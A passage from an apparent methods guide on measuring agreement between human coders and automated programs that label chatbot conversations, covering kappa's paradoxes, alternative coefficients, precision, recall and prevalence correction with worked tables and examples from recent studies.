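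The program agreed with one author on 52% of conversations (kappa 0.29) and with the other on 39% (kappa 0.12). The authors agreed with each other on 62% (kappa 0.25). Many of their disagreements were about conversations with no real task, such as one where the user says only "Hi" and gets a polite reply. One author tended to call these completed and the other not completed.

Equal thirds are very different from the real mix of labels, so Hicke and Tomlinson reweighted their results to match the full collection, which raised the estimated agreement to 72% and 81%. Their figures imply that the program labelled roughly 83% of all conversations as completed.

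| Program's label | Approximate share of all conversations | Agreement with first author | Agreement with second author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not completed | 12% | 59% | 13% |
| Partially completed | 5% | 23% | 16% |
| Completed | 83% | 77% | 95% |
| All, in equal thirds | | 52% | 39% |
| All, weighted | | 72% | 81% |

The second author agreed with the program less often than the first did in the sample, but more often after weighting. This is because the second author labelled most conversations as completed, whatever label the program gave them, and the program also labelled most of the full collection as completed. The weighted agreement correctly estimates how often a person would accept the program's label, but it doesn't show that the program can recognise an incomplete task. A program that labelled every conversation as completed would agree with the first author about 70% of the time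 and with the second about 92%, which is more than the real program's 81%.

Applying the same weights to the full tables gives kappas of about 0.3 and 0.2, which show more clearly that correcting the sample hardly improves agreement beyond chance. Hicke and Tomlinson are suitably careful to treat the program's "completed" label as a sign that the user had a concrete task, not as proof that the chatbot had carried it out.

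### How uncertain is a kappa from 20 messages?

Even a perfectly representative sample gives a somewhat different score each time researchers draw one. A rough standard error for kappa, which measures this variation, is

standard error = √(observed × (1 − observed) / number of messages) / (1 − expected)

For the code about discouraging self-harm, observed agreement is 0.85 and expected agreement is 0.50. With 20 messages, the standard error is 0.080 / 0.50, or 0.16. The 95% interval around the kappa of 0.70, about two standard errors either way, runs from about 0.39 to the maximum of 1. For positive affirmation, expected agreement is 0.70, so the standard error is 0.27 and the interval around the kappa of 0.50 runs from about 0 to 1. The formula is crude for so few messages, but the estimates would still be imprecise with a more exact method. These samples are too small to show that the program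 agrees with people better on one code than on the other.

A researcher would need about 200 messages to estimate kappa to within 0.1 for a code like discouraging self-harm, and about 540 for one like positive affirmation. The second code needs more because people and the program agree on it so often by chance, which leaves less agreement for kappa to measure. The uncertainty in recall depends on the number of positive messages, not the total. The program found all seven positives for discouraging self-harm, but that result is compatible with a recall as low as 0.59, even among messages chosen in the same way.

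For some codes, the sample provides almost no evidence about whether the program's flags are correct. In the full logs, the program flagged 6,145 chatbot messages for dismissing evidence against the user's beliefs. None of the 20 messages in that code's sample counts as flagged, so accuracy was 1.00, kappa was undefined, and none of the 6,145 flags had been tested. The program also flagged 10,390 messages for telling users that other people admire them. The sample for that code contains two such flags, and the human majority rejected both.

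The formula also assumes that researchers draw messages independently and at random. Czaplewski (1994), in *Variance approximations for assessments of classification accuracy*, points out that published formulas for map accuracy made the same assumption, and provides versions for samples drawn in groups or from separate categories. Samples of conversations need this kind of adjustment because messages from the same conversation resemble each other. If a user keeps joking that the chatbot is alive and the program codes the jokes as sincere, it may make the same mistake 20 times, and those 20 disagreements are not independent.

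Suppose a researcher codes 200 messages, ten from each of 20 conversations, and the correlation between mistakes within a conversation is 0.2. The usual adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. The 200 messages then provide about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the confidence interval is about 1.7 times as wide as it would be if all 200 were independent.

The bootstrap is a method that doesn't require estimating this correlation. The researcher draws 20 conversations at random from the original 20, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw includes all of the conversation's coded messages and any weights. The researcher calculates kappa for this new sample, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range covering the middle 95% of the results. The same procedure works for F1,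 precision and recall, and for the difference between a program's score and a person's.

Resampling single messages would make the interval too narrow, and sometimes even conversations are too small a unit to resample. One of Moore and colleagues' 19 users sent and received 121,415 messages, nearly a third of the total, and the two largest logs make up almost half. Mehta and colleagues therefore resampled users, keeping each user's conversations together, when they estimated how long delusional influence lasted. *DelusionEval* resampled both users and conversations. It found that giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason reduced delusional replies by 2.6 percentage points, but the interval ran from a reduction of 5.5 points to an increase of 0.4.

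The unit to resample depends on the claim. Resampling conversations is enough for a claim about how well the program codes these 19 people's logs. A claim about chatbot users who weren't in the study requires resampling users, and coding more messages from the same 19 people can't make up for having so few of them.

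## When does kappa mislead?

Two raters can agree on almost every message and still have a kappa near zero. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this problem in 1990, along with another in which kappa rises as the raters' flagging rates move apart. Researchers call these results the kappa paradoxes. A low kappa often correctly indicates a problem with the labels, but many researchers now cite the paradoxes as a reason to disregard it.

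### High agreement with a low kappa

Feinstein and Cicchetti's best-known example compares two tables with the same observed agreement. Here, each describes 100 messages.

| | Balanced sample | Lopsided sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag | 40 | 80 |
| Only rater A flags | 9 | 10 |
| Only rater B flags | 6 | 5 |
| Neither flags | 45 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.78 |
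| F1 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The raters disagree on 15 messages in both samples. By chance, they would have disagreed on 50 in the balanced sample but only 22 in the lopsided one, so 15 is a much smaller improvement on chance in the lopsided sample, and kappa is lower. F1 for the "flagged" label is higher there because it doesn't count the messages that neither rater flags, and the raters agree poorly on which messages those should be. Rater A left ten messages unflagged and rater B left 15, but they agreed on only five of them. F1 for the "unflagged" label is therefore 0.40, compared with 0.86 in the balanced sample.

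Codes for conversations are usually rare, so the lopsided table is more realistic with its labels swapped. The raters then agree that five messages have the code and 80 don't. Kappa stays at 0.32, but F1 falls from 0.91 to 0.40. For a rare code, kappa and F1 are both low, and only percentage agreement looks good.

### A higher kappa when the raters' totals differ

In the other paradox, observed agreement is again the same in both tables, but kappa is higher for the pair of raters whose category totals differ more.

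| | Similar totals | Different totals |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag | 45 | 25 |
| Only rater A flags | 15 | 35 |
| Only rater B flags | 25 | 5 |
| Neither flags | 15 | 35 |
| Flags from A and B | 60 and 70 | 60 and 30 |
| Observed agreement | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected agreement | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Kappa | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, describe two quantities that help explain both paradoxes. The prevalence index is the number of messages both raters flag minus the number neither flags, divided by the total. The bias index is the number only A flags minus the number only B flags, also divided by the total. Expected agreement depends on nothing else:

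expected agreement = (1 + prevalence index² − bias index²) / 2

A lopsided sample has a large prevalence index, which raises expected agreement and lowers kappa. Raters with different totals have a large bias index, which lowers expected agreement and raises kappa. In the table above, the case with similar totals has a prevalence index of 0.30 and a bias index of −0.10, while the case with different totals has a prevalence index of −0.10 and a bias index of 0.30.

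The higher kappa makes some sense, because rater B's label predicts rater A's better when their totals differ. With different totals, A flagged 25 of the 30 messages that B flagged (83%) and half of the messages that B didn't. With similar totals, A flagged 64% of the messages that B flagged and, again, half of the rest. When the totals differ, most of the disagreement comes from B's higher threshold for flagging a message, while with similar totals the raters disagree about which messages deserve a flag.

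Cohen suggested separating these two kinds of disagreement by dividing kappa by the highest value that the raters' totals allow. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* says that researchers have largely forgotten this method. Raters with 60 and 30 flags can agree on at most 70 messages, which gives a maximum kappa of 0.44, and their actual kappa was 58% of that. For the raters with 60 and 70 flags, the maximum was 0.78, and their actual kappa was 17% of it.

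Kappa is still misleading here for anyone who wants to know how many messages the code applies to. Rater A would report 60% and rater B would report 30%, so researchers should publish each rater's flagging rate next to kappa.

### Two recent cases

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the steps in records of AI agents doing scientific tasks, such as forming a hypothesis or running a test. The model also drew links between steps. For 25 of these records, three experts marked each label and link right or wrong. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 92.6% of the time, but kappa averaged only 0.067.

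The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct some of the tables. Reviewers 1 and 2 both checked 542 step labels. Reviewer 1 rejected 39, and Reviewer 2 rejected four different ones. They agreed on the other 499, or 92.1%, but their kappa was −0.014.

In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) had clinicians check invented conversations between doctors and patients. When two groups scored whether each conversation included a particular medical recommendation, 97.05% of their scores were identical, but kappa was −0.01. When they scored whether the conversation gave suitable background for the recommendation, 86.6% were identical and kappa was 0.29. Tan and colleagues attribute the low kappas to imbalanced scores, since more than 90% of conversations got the top score on both questions. Kappa's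 formula implies that chance would have produced about 97.1% identical scores on the first question and 81% on the second.

The clinicians' kappa was much higher on a question where their scores varied more. When they judged whether a conversation contained anything clinically unreasonable, they gave 44.3% of conversations the top score and about 55.5% the middle one, and kappa was 0.72.

Imbalance makes a high kappa harder to reach but doesn't rule it out. Tan and colleagues also compared people with an automated judge on whether a chatbot had named the right guideline. The people and the judge both said no in about 87% of cases, both said yes in about 5%, and gave opposite answers in another 5%. People called the rest partly right. Kappa was 0.62 because the judge and the people often agreed on the rare label as well as the common one.

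### The proposed repairs

The simplest repair is the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. It sets both indices to zero, so expected agreement is always 0.5:

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

This is the fair-coin coefficient from earlier under another name. It is 0.70 for both tables with 85% agreement, and Ríos-García and colleagues report an average of 0.853 for their reviewers. It contains the same information as the percentage agreement, although they call it more informative than kappa.

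Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, explains that statisticians developed other coefficients to avoid the kappa paradoxes. His own, called AC1, keeps Cohen's formula but changes expected agreement. If m is the average of the two raters' flagging rates, then

expected agreement = 2 × m × (1 − m)

For the loneliness table, m is 0.11, so Gwet's formula gives an expected agreement of 0.196. Scott's pi, which also uses the average rate, gives 0.804. The two figures always add up to 1 for a yes-or-no code, so as a code becomes rarer, expected agreement rises towards 1 in Scott's formula and falls towards 0 in Gwet's. Gwet's figure is what we would get if each rater tossed a fair coin for 39% of the messages and they never agreed by luck on the rest. For a code that applies to half of the messages, they would toss a coin for every message. It isn't obvious why raters should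 guess less often just because a code is rare.

Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer a third coefficient, B. Its numerator is the sum of the squares of the two agreement counts, and its denominator is the product of the raters' flag totals plus the product of their unflagged totals. They find B changes less than kappa when the labels are unbalanced.

These repairs have a serious drawback for anyone testing a program. The table below compares the program from the loneliness example with one that never flags anything.

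| Measure | Loneliness program | Program that never flags |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on unflagged messages | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on flagged messages (F1) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0 |

PABAK, AC1 and B barely distinguish a program that finds 70 of the 100 lonely messages from one that finds none. They are stable on unbalanced samples because they depend mostly on agreement about the common label.

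*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* nevertheless ranks AC1 and PABAK (which it calls G) as the best agreement coefficients. In one of its test tables, both raters label 180 of 200 items positive, and each labels ten of the others positive and ten negative, always disagreeing. AC1 is 0.89 and kappa is −0.05, which the study counts as a failure of kappa. But the raters never agree on which items are negative. The study also compares the other coefficients with G, which is percentage agreement on a different scale, so coefficients that follow percentage agreement have an advantage.

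Cicchetti and Feinstein also proposed the more useful repair, which is to report agreement on each label separately. Positive agreement is F1, and negative agreement is F1 with the labels swapped. For Reviewers 1 and 2, agreement is 0.96 on accepted labels and 0 on rejected ones. These two numbers explain the low kappa better than any single corrected coefficient could.

### Is a low kappa sometimes correct?

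Some statisticians don't think the first paradox needs fixing. Werner Vach argued in 2005 that kappa's dependence on the base rate is harmless, and Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, has long argued that labels that don't vary provide no evidence of reliability. If nearly every message gets the same label, the sample can't show whether the raters know when to use the other label.

*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test of this argument. Three language models, Llama, Olmo and Qwen, judged whether a medical chatbot's answers suggested laboratory tests or a specialist. Their labels were nearly always "no".

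| Pair | Observed agreement | PABAK | AC1 | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Olmo | 97.58% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Olmo and Qwen | 96.24% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.375 |

Liu and colleagues published the agreement and kappa figures. The other columns are calculated from those figures by assuming that Llama never said yes, which fits the results for all three pairs of models. Olmo would then have said yes to 2.4% of the answers and Qwen to 3.8%, including 1.2% where both said yes. Olmo and Qwen would therefore have agreed on about half of Olmo's positive answers, and Llama and Olmo on none. Kappa and F1 are correctly higher for Olmo and Qwen, but PABAK and AC1 are higher for Llama and Olmo. Liu and colleagues conclude that the low kappas are correct, because the models don't agree on which answers deserve a yes.

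An index based on information theory also supports the low kappas. *Beyond kappa* (Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti, 2020) proposes this index, partly to correct kappa's flaws, and it measures how much information one rater's labels give about the other's. The paper compares two tables, one balanced and one lopsided, each with 84% agreement. Kappa was almost two thirds lower in the lopsided table (0.25 versus 0.68), and the index was about four fifths lower (0.07 versus 0.37). One rater's labels therefore gave little information about the other's in the lopsided table.

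The same is true of some ratings on longer scales. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators gave nearly every summary of a legal issue a 4 or a 5. Weighted kappa for satisfaction with the reasoning was 0.24 or 0.13, depending on how disagreements were penalized, and the study attributes these low values to the kappa paradox. But the ordinary correlation between their ratings, which involves no model of guessing, was only 0.17, so the annotators agreed that the summaries were good but agreed little on which were better.

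A low kappa on a rare label doesn't show that raters can't recognise it. Suppose two people code 100 messages and each flags two. If they flag the same two, kappa is 1. If they have only one in common, it is 0.49, and if they have none in common, it is −0.02. A single slip can therefore halve kappa, so the result is very weak evidence of either person's ability.

Ríos-García and colleagues' data contain both situations. Reviewers 2 and 3 had a kappa of −0.006 on 415 step labels, but they seem to have rejected only five between them, which is too few to learn much from. Reviewer 1's 39 rejections are much more informative, because Reviewer 2 rated the same items and agreed with none of the rejections. Kappa is near zero in both cases, so researchers need to publish the counts behind it to show the difference.

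Kappa also reveals a weakness in another comparison from that study. The reviewers agreed with the model on 95.7% of labels and links, and with each other on 92.6%. Ríos-García and colleagues take this to mean that the model's labels are about as good as an expert's. But here a reviewer agrees with the model just by accepting its label, so reviewers who reject different labels will always agree with the model more than with each other. For example, if one reviewer rejects 7% of labels and another rejects a different 1%, they disagree with the model on 7% and 1% respectively, but with each other on 8%.

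A high acceptance rate is good evidence that most of a model's labels look right to experts. Testing whether experts agree about mistakes requires more mistakes to judge, so researchers may need to deliberately sample items that are likely to be wrong. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 for some samples in which one annotator used only the common label, and cites a high AC1 as evidence of strong reliability. The AC1 shows that the annotators usually gave the same answer, but those samples can't show whether they would recognise the same errors.

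### How much do raters really guess?

The case against kappa is stronger if we take its chance correction literally. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue that chance-corrected coefficients are calculated as if raters guessed deliberately and as often as possible. Real raters mostly try to answer, and guess only when they can't tell.

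Zhao and colleagues tested this with a task that has right answers. More than 300 people looked at bars on a screen and judged which was longest. The researchers made the task harder by making the two longest bars closer in length, and assumed that anyone who couldn't see the difference was equally likely to pick either. Two people who guess should then agree on the wrong bar as often as on the right one, so doubling the number of wrong agreements gives the number of agreements due to luck. Subtracting this from observed agreement gives what they call true reliability.

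They assembled 384 sets of 100 paired ratings from these judgements. The number of possible answers ranged from two to eight, and the mix of correct answers varied. True reliability averaged 0.555.

| Measure | Average value | Average error | Variation in true reliability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0.685 | 0.130 | 84% |
| AC1 | 0.600 | 0.093 | 72% |
| Coefficient S (PABAK if there are two answers) | 0.556 | 0.096 | 69% |
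| Kappa | 0.240 | 0.324 | 31% |

Kappa, Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha did equally badly. Kappa averaged 0.37 when the correct answers were evenly balanced and 0.04 when one answer was correct 99% of the time, although true reliability hardly changed. As the task went from easiest to hardest, actual chance agreement rose from 2% to 38%, but kappa's estimate of it fell from 63% to 51%.

This is good evidence that expected agreement doesn't measure how often people guess, but weaker evidence that percentage agreement is a better measure for coding conversations. Suppose two people each correctly code 85% of the messages that express loneliness and 85% of those that don't, and their errors are independent. They code 1,000 messages from a sample where loneliness is common, then 1,000 from one where it is rare.

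| | 500 lonely messages | 10 lonely messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages each person flags | 500 | 157 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 85% | 5% |
| Observed agreement | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| AC1 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The two people are equally skilled in both samples, and percentage agreement reflects this. Kappa falls because almost all of their flags in the second sample are false alarms, yet AC1 rises. Zhao and colleagues define reliability by how often raters know the answer, but someone searching for lonely messages needs to know whether the flagged messages are actually lonely.

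People also guess differently when they code text than when they compare the lengths of bars. Someone who can't tell which of two bars is longer has no reason to prefer either, but a coder who is unsure whether a message expresses loneliness will probably leave it unflagged if the code is rare. Two unsure coders would then agree more often than two coin tosses, so their guessing is closer to Cohen's model of chance. Zhao and colleagues call for more experiments to test their results.

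Kappa's expected agreement is easier to defend as a baseline than as an estimate of how much agreement is due to luck. A program can easily learn how often to flag, so it is useful to know how much agreement it would reach from that alone.

### Kappa as a score for a program

Other critics accept that chance matters but think kappa is the wrong way to correct for it when human labels are the answer key. Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, argues that kappa and its relatives are unsuitable for classifiers because they treat the program and the answer key as interchangeable. He prefers a measure called informedness:

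informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Informedness is 0 for a program that flags at random, however often it flags, and 1 for a perfect program. Powers gives an example in which 80% of the items are positive and a program labels 15% of items correctly and the rest at random. If 80% of the random labels are positive, informedness and kappa are both 0.15. If only 20% are positive, informedness is still 0.15 but kappa falls to 0.08.

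Markedness is the counterpart of informedness, calculated from the program's labels instead of the answer key's. It is precision plus the share of unflagged items that are truly negative, minus 1. The Matthews correlation is the geometric mean of informedness and markedness, and it equals the ordinary correlation between the two sets of yes-or-no labels. Powers recommends it for comparing two raters when neither is the answer key. Rosario Delgado and Xavier-Andoni Tibau argued in 2019 that researchers should also use it instead of kappa for classifiers, because kappa can give a worse classifier the higher score when classes are unbalanced. Davide Chicco and colleagues also preferred it to kappa in 2021.

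Using the notation from earlier, where p and q are the two flagging rates and a is the share of messages that both raters flag,

Matthews correlation = (a − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The Matthews correlation equals kappa when the raters flag equally often, and is otherwise further from zero. For the loneliness program, both round to 0.59. On Moore and colleagues' 560 chatbot messages, where the program flagged 299 and people flagged 191, the Matthews correlation is 0.61 and kappa is 0.57.

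The measures can rank programs differently if the programs flag messages at very different rates. The next table compares two programs on 1,000 messages, of which people flagged 100.

| | Cautious program | Eager program |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely messages found | 45 | 90 |
| False alarms | 55 | 210 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Informedness | 0.39 | 0.67 |

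Kappa is higher for the cautious program, the Matthews correlation and informedness are higher for the eager one, and F1 is the same for both. None of these rankings is correct for every purpose. The eager program would be better for finding messages that a person will read anyway, and the cautious one would be better for estimating how many users are lonely, since it flags the right number of messages.

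The criticism of kappa therefore matters most when the human labels are trustworthy and the program flags much more or less often than people do. Switching to the Matthews correlation doesn't resolve the first paradox, because it falls from 0.70 to 0.33 between the balanced and lopsided tables with 85% agreement, almost exactly as kappa does. Informedness can be high for a rare code even when most of the program's flags are wrong. A program with a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 has an informedness of 0.80, but if the code applies to 1% of messages, about 85% of its flags are wrong.

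### Combining several codes

A codebook with 20 codes produces 20 kappas, and researchers often want one number. Powers warns that averaging kappas across classes has no clear meaning, and suggests adding up the counts instead. Adding up the counts can be much worse than averaging the kappas when the classes are separate codes with different base rates. In the next example, two raters judge 100 messages for each of two codes, choosing at random which ones to flag. They both flag 90% of the messages for the common code and 10% for the rare one.

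| | Common code | Rare code | Both codes combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Only one flags | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Neither flags | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

The kappa for the two codes combined is 0.64, although the raters agree no better than chance on either code. It shows only that both raters apply the common code more often than the rare one. The combined F1 is just as misleading.

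An average of the separate kappas would correctly be 0 here, but averages can hide large differences. Ríos-García and colleagues' average of 0.067 comes from six kappas between −0.014 and 0.233. Researchers also have to decide how to handle undefined kappas. *Whose Safety?* (2026) couldn't calculate kappa for a set of papers that all had the same label by design, and reported percentage agreement and AC1 instead. Leaving codes with undefined kappas out of an average can make it look as if the researchers tested the whole codebook. Listing every code with its counts is safer.

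### "Moderate", "substantial" and "almost perfect"

Many papers describe kappa in words, using a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch admitted that these divisions were arbitrary. Other authors chose different ones, which *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* compares. A kappa of 0.77 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, "good" on Douglas Altman's and "excellent" on Joseph Fleiss's. A kappa of 0.35 is "fair" on the first two scales and "poor" on Fleiss's.

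The verbal labels for kappa also don't account for the base rate or the quality of the human coding. For example, the perfect program's kappa of 0.22 for a code that applies to 1% of messages would count as only "fair" agreement.

Labels such as "slight" and "almost perfect" are even less reliable when applied to coefficients other than kappa. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether the points in peer reviews were correct, and they agreed on 84.7% of the 568 points from human reviewers. In the study's table, this agreement is "slight" by kappa (0.12) and "almost perfect" by AC1 (0.81).

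For 340 points from AI reviewers, percentage agreement and AC1 were only slightly higher than for human reviews, at 87.6% and 0.84, but kappa was 0.47. Both AC1 values count as "almost perfect" agreement. Yet if the two scientists in each pair rejected points equally often, then when one called a point incorrect, the other agreed about 20% of the time for human reviews and 54% for AI reviews.

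## When are precision, recall or error rates the better choice?

Separate error rates are better than any single score when researchers need to know about misses and false alarms individually. Kappa and F1 both count the two errors as equally bad and combine them in one number, which can hide this information. For example, a team looking for suicidal messages needs to know how many the program misses, and a team estimating how common those messages are needs to know whether the program's misses and false alarms cancel out.

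### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The eager program from the last section found 45 more lonely messages than the cautious one and raised 155 more false alarms, although both had the same F1. The eager program is the better choice if a miss is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm. That is surely true if a false alarm only takes a trained reader half a minute to check and a miss could lead to a death. It is less obvious if each flag automatically sends the police to someone's home.

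If a program's scores are accurate probabilities, costs also determine the best cut-off for flagging a message:

cut-off = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the program should flag every message with at least a 1% chance of being positive. In the earlier example of Lipton and colleagues' rule, tuning for F1 gave a cut-off of 32%, which is right only if a miss is about twice as bad as a false alarm.

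Moore and colleagues set a strict cut-off of nine for sensitive codes because they wanted few false alarms. Two researchers read every message flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts and discussed any disagreements. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts (precision 0.85) and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts (precision 0.62). In the validation sample, precision had been 0.80 for both.

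This review removed the false alarms from the team's counts, but it can't measure recall because it covered only flagged messages. The logs contain roughly 182,000 user messages. If one in every 10,000 unflagged messages were suicidal, the program would have missed about 18 and its recall would be 0.79. If the rate were one in 1,000, it would have missed about 182 and its recall would be 0.27. The validation sample is too small to show which rate is closer to the truth. To be reasonably sure that the rate was below one in 10,000, someone would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen unflagged messages without finding a miss. It would take much less work to start with the messages that scored just below nine, where misses are most likely.

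Misses can also affect what researchers conclude from the messages they find. In the confirmed suicidal cases, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help 56.4% of the time. But a strict cut-off favours explicit messages, and Moore and colleagues point out that people may use euphemisms for suicide. A chatbot might respond worse to those messages, and the 56.4% figure wouldn't reflect that.

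The surest way to measure recall is to have people read everything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) did this in *Catching One in Five* to test an automated check meant to catch bad conversations with a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the check had caught two, a recall of 0.22 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.55). In another batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, none of which the check had caught.

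This was partly because nobody had connected the check to the language model that assessed the conversations. The model noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the customer's cart or with confirming the order, but the model had no category for such problems and filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The check didn't use the model's scores anyway, and failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. A study comparing the model's notes with human judgement could have found good agreement even though the system as a whole caught nothing.

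### Labels settled by discussion or outside evidence

Precision and recall are easiest to defend when the reference labels are better than one person's first reading. Moore and colleagues' two reviewers had to settle their disagreements. In Zhang and colleagues' largest batch, a second reviewer tried to refute each of the 147 suspected problems, and 85 survived. Their reviewers could also see the chatbot's actions, so they didn't have to rely on its messages to tell whether it had placed an order. With labels like these, a mismatch is much more likely to be the program's mistake, so it makes sense to call a flag wrong.

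Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. That goes a little far, because a program that never flags anything can still have high accuracy. But reporting recall and specificity is enough to reveal this problem without kappa.

Researchers can still compare the program with people by scoring the labels each person gave before the discussion against the final labels, just as they score the program's. Boguslav and Cohen describe a competition to extract timelines from clinical notes. Many systems scored higher against the reference labels than two annotators scored against each other, but only a few scored higher than the annotators did against the adjudicator who made the final decisions. The comparison favours people if the adjudicator saw their labels first, because the final labels will then tend to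 follow theirs.

For a code such as loneliness, discussion produces a considered judgement, but other judgements may also be reasonable. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, define the right answer for subjective codes as the label that a chosen adjudication procedure would give. This definition gives precision and recall a clear meaning, but it doesn't establish whether the procedure captures loneliness.

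### Marking phrases instead of messages

Sometimes raters mark the words that express something instead of labelling a whole message. Moore and colleagues' program had to quote the words that supported each score, but the team compared only yes-or-no labels for whole messages when they validated it.

Suppose a person marks 40 phrases as lonely and a program marks 50, and 30 of the phrases match exactly. Precision is 30/50, or 0.60, recall is 30/40, or 0.75, and F1 is 0.67. Calculating kappa also requires the number of phrases that neither marked, and there is no natural way to count them. GATE's *IAA Measures for Classification Tasks*, part of the manual for a text-annotation tool, gives this as the reason people don't calculate kappa when they mark the names of people or places. A 100-word message contains 5,050 possible phrases of one or more consecutive words. Counting every possible phrase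 would only bring kappa close to F1, because the person and the program would both leave almost all of them unmarked.

Researchers could treat each word as an item and calculate kappa, but then one long phrase would count as much as several short ones. With F1, they have to decide what counts as a match. If eight more of the phrases overlap without matching exactly, accepting them raises F1 from 0.67 to 0.84, so researchers need to state their matching rule. Kappa becomes usable again if someone has already picked out the phrases and the raters only have to sort them into types.

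The same problem arises with the defects in Zhang and colleagues' paper. Nobody can count the defects that a conversation doesn't contain, but calculating recall requires only the defects that reviewers found.

### Estimating how common something is

Many studies use a program to estimate how often something happens, and a program can get the total right while miscoding many messages. Suppose two programs code the same 1,000 messages, 100 of which truly express loneliness.

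| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely messages found | 63 | 90 |
| Misses | 37 | 10 |
| False alarms | 37 | 90 |
| **Messages flagged** | **100** | **180** |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Precision | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Programs A and B have almost the same kappa and F1, although program B reports nearly twice as many lonely messages as there are. Readers can detect the overcount if a study reports precision and recall separately, because recall divided by precision equals the number of flags divided by the number of true cases. This ratio is 1.8 for program B and 1 for program A.

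That ratio holds only for samples with the same base rate. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful because they let researchers work out what a program would report in other samples, provided its error rates stay the same.

| Truly lonely, per 1,000 | Program A flags | Program B flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47 | 108 |
| 100 | 100 | 180 |
| 200 | 159 | 260 |

Program A's count is right only when 10% of messages are lonely, because its misses and false alarms cancel out at that rate. When 1% are lonely, it reports almost five times the true number.

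False alarms matter most when the thing being counted is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If one view in 1,000 goes to such content, a program that finds 90% of it and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everything else will overestimate the total by 90%. The team therefore writes its instructions to keep false alarms as low as possible while holding recall above a minimum. A team screening for suicidal messages would usually aim for the highest recall it could get and accept more false alarms.

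### Correcting the count

If researchers know a program's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct its count. The share of messages it flags is made up of true cases it finds and other messages it wrongly flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

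For program B, the corrected proportion is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08/0.80 = 0.10. This gives a corrected count of 100, which matches the true count. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction when a language model marks another model's answers right or wrong.

Researchers have to estimate the two error rates, and small errors in those estimates can change the corrected count a lot. With 900 truly negative messages, the 95% interval for program B's specificity runs from about 0.88 to 0.92. Across that range, the corrected count rises from 77 to 122, even if everything else is exact. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity plus specificity is only slightly above 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The correction fails for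 a program that flags nothing, as Zhang and colleagues note about their automated check. Sensitivity is then 0 and specificity is 1, so the formula divides zero by zero.

The correction also requires the error rates to be the same in the sample and in the full collection. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used it for a program that judged whether points from different reviewers were similar. The program had found 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The team applied these rates to 65,704 pairs and acknowledged assuming that the rates were constant. Their confidence intervals allow for uncertainty about the rates, which studies often leave out.

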